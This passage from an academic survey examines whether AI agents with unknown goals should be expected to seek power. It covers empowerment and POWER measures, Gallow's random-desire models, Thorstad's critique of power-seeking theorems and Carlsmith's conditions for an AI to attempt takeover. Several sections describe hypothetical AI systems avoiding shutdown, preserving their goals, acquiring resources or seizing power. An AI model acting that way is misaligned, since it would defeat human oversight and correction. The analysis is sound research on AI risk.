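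A simpler measure is the number of states an agent can reach. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) use this and related measures to train artificial agents to help others without knowing their goals. In one test, a helper can hold a door open for another agent, which has to go through it to reach an apple. The helper gets a reward only for increasing the variety of states the other agent can reach. Across three environments, helpers trained this way did about as well as helpers trained explicitly to cooperate, and sometimes better. Franzmeyer and colleagues also found cases where giving the other agent more choice led to poor results.

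### Influence over things that don't matter

Suppose a customer at the baker's shop has one of four possible goals. A machine with four buttons can satisfy any of them and gives him 2 bits of empowerment. Another machine can light up the shop sign in 1,024 colours and gives him 10 bits, although the colour makes no difference to any of the four goals.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, examine this kind of failure. They compare empowerment with a measure of *individual power* due to Heitzig and Potham, which starts with a list of goals the agent might have. If C(g) is the chance that the agent would achieve goal g if it tried, its individual power is

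log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the listed goals and ζ is at least 1. With the four-button machine, every C(g) is 1, so individual power is log₂4 = 2. If the sign is all the customer has, every C(g) is 0 and individual power is minus infinity.

Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 to favour reliability. With ζ = 2, certainty of achieving two of the four goals gives a sum of 2, while an even chance of each of the four gives 1. The average of the four chances would be 1/2 in both cases.

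Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that being able to achieve many different goals guarantees a certain amount of empowerment. As the sign shows, empowerment doesn't guarantee that an agent can achieve many goals. An agent's goals can also affect what happens without being achieved. If someone rewires the four-button machine so that every button satisfies the wrong goal, an observer who knows the wiring can still work out from the result what the customer wanted, even though the customer never gets it. In simulations with random environments, the scores tended to rise and fall together, but they ranked the same state highest only about half the time.

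### What counts as more

The measures give different results even for simple changes. The table compares an agent that can have a or b for certain with agents in four other positions. For POWER, each outcome is an end state whose reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Options | By inclusion | After relabelling | POWER | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a or b | – | – | 0.67 | 1 |
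| a, b or c | more | more | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| c, d or e | unranked | more | 0.75 | 1.58 |
| a, b or a coin toss between them | same | same | 0.67 | 1 |
| a, or a 90% chance of b and otherwise a | less | less | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Adding a coin toss changes none of these measures, although it would raise a simple count of the options. Making b less reliable lowers POWER only slightly, because an agent that prefers b still usually gets it. Empowerment falls by about a quarter, because it is now harder to infer from the outcome what the agent did.

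Benson-Tilsen and Soares do not score positions. In their model, an extra resource matters only if it makes a better final state attainable. This test is close to the rule for a known agent and needs some of the same information about what the agent values.

Like a count of options, every column in the table depends on how finely the observer describes the outcomes. Suppose a and b are shop refits, and the agent can now have each in any of eight colours instead of only white. If the observer treats each colour of each refit as a separate outcome, there are now sixteen outcomes. The new position includes the old one, POWER rises to 0.94, and empowerment rises to 4 bits. But if agents of this kind never care about colour, the best refit is worth no more to them than before.

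Tarsney's symmetry condition has the same effect, because it makes a random agent as likely to care about the difference between white and cream as about the difference between the two refits. Colour doesn't affect individual power if no goal on the list involves it, but then the observer has to know which goals belong on the list.

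## Whether agents with unknown goals should be expected to seek more means

An agent would often be better off in another position but have no good reason to try to get there. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that artificial agents with almost any final goals would try to survive, keep their desires, improve themselves and acquire resources. In 2012 Nick Bostrom set out a well-known version of the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that certain means would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These means include survival, unchanged goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

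Bostrom combined this with the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that an agent of any intelligence could have any final goal. If both are true, we might be able to predict how a superintelligent AI system would pursue its goal while knowing nothing about what the goal is. Even a system whose only final goal was to calculate the digits of π would, in many situations, have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats. Bostrom suggested, with many hedges, that the default outcome of creating a superintelligent system is an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction.

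### Useful to have or rational to pursue

Gallow separates Bostrom's claim that certain means would be useful to an agent if it had them from his claim that it is rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail.

The agent with 10 units and a threshold goal is in a similar position if it has only a 15% chance of getting the 6 units it lacks. Those units would help it, but it should take its fallback.

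The claim about usefulness is easy to defend, and on some definitions it is trivial. If "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more power is useful to everyone by definition. But this doesn't show that agents will seek power. As Gallow points out, a free supply of birthday candles can't harm an agent either, and nobody predicts that superintelligent agents will collect them.

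Someone might reply that a superintelligent agent would seek resources because getting them would have so little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply makes an assumption about its desires. That seems only partly right. Whatever the agent wants, it can't use the time and energy it spends getting resources for anything else, and a more capable agent may need less of both. But how much it minds the work, or the risk of failure, depends on its desires.

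Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* (2024), argues that Bostrom's reasoning also needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. One kind of account defines promoting a goal as making it more probable, while another appeals to how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin concludes that either kind undermines the argument's alarming conclusions. For a maximiser, though, raising the probability of one goal is never enough to justify an act, because expected utility also depends on the act's other effects.

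### Agents with random desires

To test the claim about rational pursuit, Gallow asks what an observer should predict if he knows an agent's options but not its desires. He represents desires by assigning a number to each way the world could turn out, which he calls a *world*. The numbers are random, subject to three main conditions:

- The observer expects every world to satisfy the agent's desires equally well, on average.
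- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it.
- The numbers are independent, so learning how much the agent likes one world reveals nothing about how much it likes another.

Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts, however complicated their consequences. This is because every possible set of desires has an equally likely mirror image, in which each world that was above the average is the same distance below it, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses the agent's ranking of the two acts. So if the baker's desires were random in this sense, an observer should think her equally likely to prefer the refit or the catering plan.

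With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow shows this by adding the assumption that the numbers all follow the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The agent is then more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance, as measured by

√(Σ P(w | a)²),

where the sum runs over all worlds w. This is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for an even chance of two worlds and 0.5 for an equal chance of four. An act that could lead to many worlds mixes ones the agent likes with ones it dislikes, so its expected utility tends to be close to the average. An act that leads to a single world is more likely to have an extreme expected utility, which makes it more likely to be the best option and also more likely to be the worst.

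Gallow also finds that in a choice between n acts, each has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being the best, provided that no two acts could lead to the same world. An act has a 50% chance of beating any given rival, and if it beats one, it is more likely to beat the next, because the agent probably likes it. This lower limit is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four, but only about 0.2% for ten. The observer therefore can't rule out any act, but when there are many, the limit is of little help in predicting which one the agent will choose.

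### Caring how an outcome comes about

The condition that no two acts could lead to the same world defines what Gallow calls a *grand-world* decision. The description of each world then includes which act the agent chose, so the agent can care about that as well as about the result. In a *small-world* decision, different acts can lead to the same world, and the agent's desires can't distinguish between the ways of getting there. (Gallow adapts the terms from Savage, whose "small worlds" were something slightly different.)

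Suppose an agent can have a, b or c for certain, or enter a draw with an equal chance of each. In the small-world version, the draw can't be better than choosing its favourite, and it is as good only if the agent likes all three equally. In the grand-world version, winning a in the draw is a different world from choosing a, and the agent might enjoy not knowing what it will get. If its desires are independent and normally distributed, it enters the draw about 19% of the time and chooses each certain option about 27% of the time.

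This affects any argument that one position is better because it offers everything another does and more. In the earlier choice between a position that offers only a and one that offers a or b, an agent that cares only about the result chooses the larger set with probability 3/4. If the agent also cares how it gets there, reaching a through the larger set is a different outcome from reaching a through the smaller one, so neither set contains the other. There are then three possible outcomes, two of them in the larger set, and the probability falls to 2/3.

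Allowing for all possible desires about the route undermines the stronger predictions more. An observer who does so can't be certain which position a random agent will choose, even in cases where Tarsney can.

Gallow thinks we should study grand-world decisions because real agents face them. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to gather resources. A model that ignores how the agent reaches an outcome leaves out the calculating time it would lose by stopping.

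But his assumption of independence goes to the opposite extreme. It implies that knowing how much the baker wants to own the building with a loan from one bank reveals nothing about how much she wants to own it with a loan from another. Most agents we know of care a lot about results and somewhat about how they get them, so the truth is probably between the two models.

### Steps that leave more choices open

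Resources and skills are useful mainly because of what an agent can do with them later, so a model of single choices isn't enough to determine whether we should expect agents with unknown goals to seek them. Gallow also considers sequences of choices. In one of his examples, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's.

Suppose an agent is offered ten prizes, one a day, and must take the tenth if it gets that far. It has ten plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. The agent is equally likely to prefer any of the ten plans, so it waits on the first day 90% of the time. Gallow shows that agents with random goals lean towards options that leave them more choices later, whether they settle on a complete plan at the start or decide each step by predicting what they will choose afterwards.

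The same reasoning explains why these agents tend to keep their desires. Suppose an agent that keeps its desires can later choose a or b, while an agent that changes them will choose a. Two of the three possible worlds are available only to an agent that keeps its desires, so an agent with random desires keeps them two times out of three. The argument in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* doesn't affect this result, because Gallow's agent compares the worlds using the desires it has when it decides.

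An agent that tends to leave itself more choices won't necessarily try to survive. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. If the game can last five rounds, the agent has six possible plans. Five of them begin with roulette, so an agent equally likely to choose any plan would probably start by risking its life. Similarly, getting rid of other people might leave an agent with fewer choices, since other people often force decisions on it.

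A reader of Gallow's draft objected that instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, which his result about pairs of acts doesn't address. If each "act" is a many-step plan, any two plans can be equally likely to be preferred even though nearly all the best plans start the same way, as in the small example of the ten prizes.

Gallow replied that he had started with single choices to introduce the main ideas and had then extended the results to sequences. He thought that plans for acquiring power are more numerous, which favours them, but leave more to chance, which counts against them. He said he had no idea which effect would be stronger in the case the reader described.

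Either effect can be larger. Suppose one branch offers two plans and another offers three. If every plan has a guaranteed result, the agent takes the branch with three plans 60% of the time. If each of those three plans instead has four equally likely results, that figure falls to about 44%.

The reader also raised a version of the objection that involves neither effect. Suppose an agent can make a greenhouse one degree warmer or colder with its current system, or ten degrees warmer or colder if it first builds a better one. Each route offers two plans, and the result of each plan is certain. If the agent's desires about the four results are independent, it builds the better system half the time. If it wants the greenhouse as warm as possible, or as cold as possible, it always builds the better system, unless building costs too much. If it wants the greenhouse exactly one degree warmer, it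 never builds the better system.

For many goals, such as wanting more warmth, similar results are about equally good and larger changes can achieve more. Gallow's model leaves out this structure, so it may well underestimate how often agents would want better tools. But adding the structure requires an assumption about the agent's goals, and the argument was supposed to work without one.

Gallow accepts that his results somewhat support the thesis, but he warns against treating "more likely than the alternatives" as "likely". If you ask people to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't pick either. He concludes that to predict how future AI systems will behave, researchers need to find out what desires those systems are likely to have, if any.

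### What the power-seeking theorems leave out

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, draws a distinction similar to Gallow's, between an agent pursuing power and an agent pursuing so much power that its success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He says that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

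Some philosophers who take the risk seriously accept this point. In *AI Survival Stories*, a reply to critics of their earlier work on how humanity might survive advanced AI, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) grant that AI systems might want power to some extent without wanting it strongly enough to cause human extinction. They compare such systems to states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, partly because states may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

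Thorstad makes five criticisms of the theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares and of Turner and colleagues as evidence for the claim about catastrophe. He doesn't dispute the proofs. One criticism, about designers, concerns what "most" means in the theorems. The other four are about applying the theorems to real AI systems.

His first complaint, *premise shifting*, is that the theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs. Turner and colleagues' results are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. They might help explain why people would struggle to stop an agent that was already trying to take power, but they don't give a reason to expect an agent to try. Turner and colleagues conjecture but don't prove that agents will also accumulate resources at others' expense.

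Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that an agent will take useful resources from a region it doesn't care about. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning because he cares little for their welfare. Whether an agent that does care would take the resources depends on what it would gain and how much harm it would do, and moral philosophers have long discussed ways to rule out the worst of these trade-offs. This criticism seems right, although even an unsurprising theorem can help check which assumptions a conclusion needs.

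The *wise fool* problem is that the theorems treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but model them with tools such as simple reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. Thorstad thinks agents this clever could represent and respond to reasons against overpowering humanity. This seems a weak objection to theorems about maximisers, since an agent can understand every reason against an act and still have a utility function that gives those reasons no weight. The objection is stronger against Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that their results extend to goals that trained systems develop internally, because it isn't clear that rewards shape those goals in the way the theorems require.

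*Designer neutrality* means assuming almost nothing about the people who build an agent. Turner and colleagues base their "most" on a count of rearranged rewards. Thorstad points out that this count can't affect how a particular agent behaves, because the agent acts on the rewards it expects without considering how they might have been rearranged. The count could help an outside observer only if designers might easily have produced one of the rearranged versions instead.

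Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, repeats a comparison he heard from the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't work. Carlsmith considers it an open empirical question whether AI developers can select the goals they want as reliably as a factory assembles cars.

Thorstad tests the counting argument further by replacing the single state in which an agent is switched off with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. With one off state and three other end states, a patient agent avoids being switched off in three quarters of the rearrangements. If designers replace the off state with 30 dream states, 30 of the 33 end states are in Dreamland, so the agent enters it in about 91%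 of the rearrangements.

If agents behaved this way, designers could make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. It seems much more plausible that agents would treat all the dream states as roughly the same, in which case counting states doesn't tell us what they will do. The colours of the baker's refit raised the same difficulty.

On *threat durability*, Thorstad argues that some of the dangers may have simple technical solutions. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's Bit Universe, the agent takes resources from regions it values less and uses them in regions it values more. If designers give the region where people live a high enough weight, the agent will move resources into it. Designers could also cap the agent's utility, or have it give less weight to acts that people would probably judge catastrophic.

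These solutions work in the models, where designers choose the agent's utility function directly. Whether they would work in practice depends on how closely designers can control what a trained system values. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) extends Gallow's argument by suggesting that some arguments about power-seeking may depend heavily on technical assumptions about a system's architecture.

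Finally, Thorstad objects to the *amorality* of the agents in the theorems. Suppose a man can help an old lady, insult her, mug her or murder her. Morally, helping is best, but in 18 of the 24 ways of rearranging the four values among the acts, another act comes first. This doesn't make it likely that a fairly decent man with imperfect moral motivation will harm her, because we have no reason to think his values are a random rearrangement of the right ones.

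Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce many human moral judgements, so the claim that more advanced ones won't understand why disempowering humanity is wrong needs an argument. He treats motivation as a separate question, and it matters more here, because a system could predict what people will call wrong even if its utility function gives no weight to avoiding it.

### What a prediction needs

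Carlsmith lists conditions for an AI system to have a rational reason to try to take over the world. He focuses on this extreme case for simplicity, but the conditions apply to milder ways of seeking power too:

- The system can make plans, act on them and carry them through.
- The plans it considers include ones for taking power.
- It cares about causing some outcome in the world, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.
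- It cares about events far enough ahead for there to be time to get the power and use it.
- Its incentives, taken together, favour the attempt.

He divides the incentives into five parts: how satisfied the system would be without taking power, how much better off it would be if it succeeded, how much it dislikes what it would have to do to succeed, its chance of success, and how bad it would find failure. These fit the earlier break-even formula, p > (F − L) / (S − L). The table changes one part at a time, starting with the agent from the worked example.

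| Agent | Fallback (F) | After success (S) | After failure (L) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40 | 100 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Has a better fallback | 70 | 100 | 24 | 0.61 |
| Gains less from success | 40 | 60 | 24 | 0.44 |
| Loses 20 by disliking the steps | 40 | 80 | 4 | 0.47 |
| Suffers more from failure | 40 | 100 | −60 | 0.63 |

All five agents would be better off succeeding than taking their fallback, so in that sense more means would be useful to each of them. With a 40% chance of success, only the first should try. An observer who knows that they would all benefit from success still can't tell which of them will try.

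In a 2021 report, Carlsmith made much the same point about people. Few would do well to devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, similarly hold that the instrumental value of resources depends on the system and its constraints.

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for catastrophe relies heavily on the assumption that some AI systems will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many routes. If success is almost certain, it hardly matters how bad failure would be. If there are many routes, the system can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it strongly dislikes. Even a system that wanted only to make at least one paperclip might then take power to make sure it had succeeded, because it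 would give up almost nothing by doing so.

Without that assumption, all five parts matter. Greater ability may improve an agent's fallback as well as its chance of success, because an agent that could seize what it wants may also be able to earn or buy it. Suppose greater ability raises the worked example's chance of success from 50% to 90%, but also raises its fallback from 40 to 95. The break-even probability then rises from 21% to 93%. Since the chance of success is now below break-even, the agent should decline an attempt it should previously have made.

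An observer can estimate some of these quantities without knowing the agent's final goals. He may know how well guarded a resource is, how long it would take to acquire, and what others would do to an agent that tried and failed. He will find it harder to judge how good the fallback is, how much the agent dislikes the steps, and how far ahead it cares, because these depend on its goals. For example, he would need to know that an agent wants only to deliver coffee within five minutes to predict that it won't seek power that takes longer than that to acquire.
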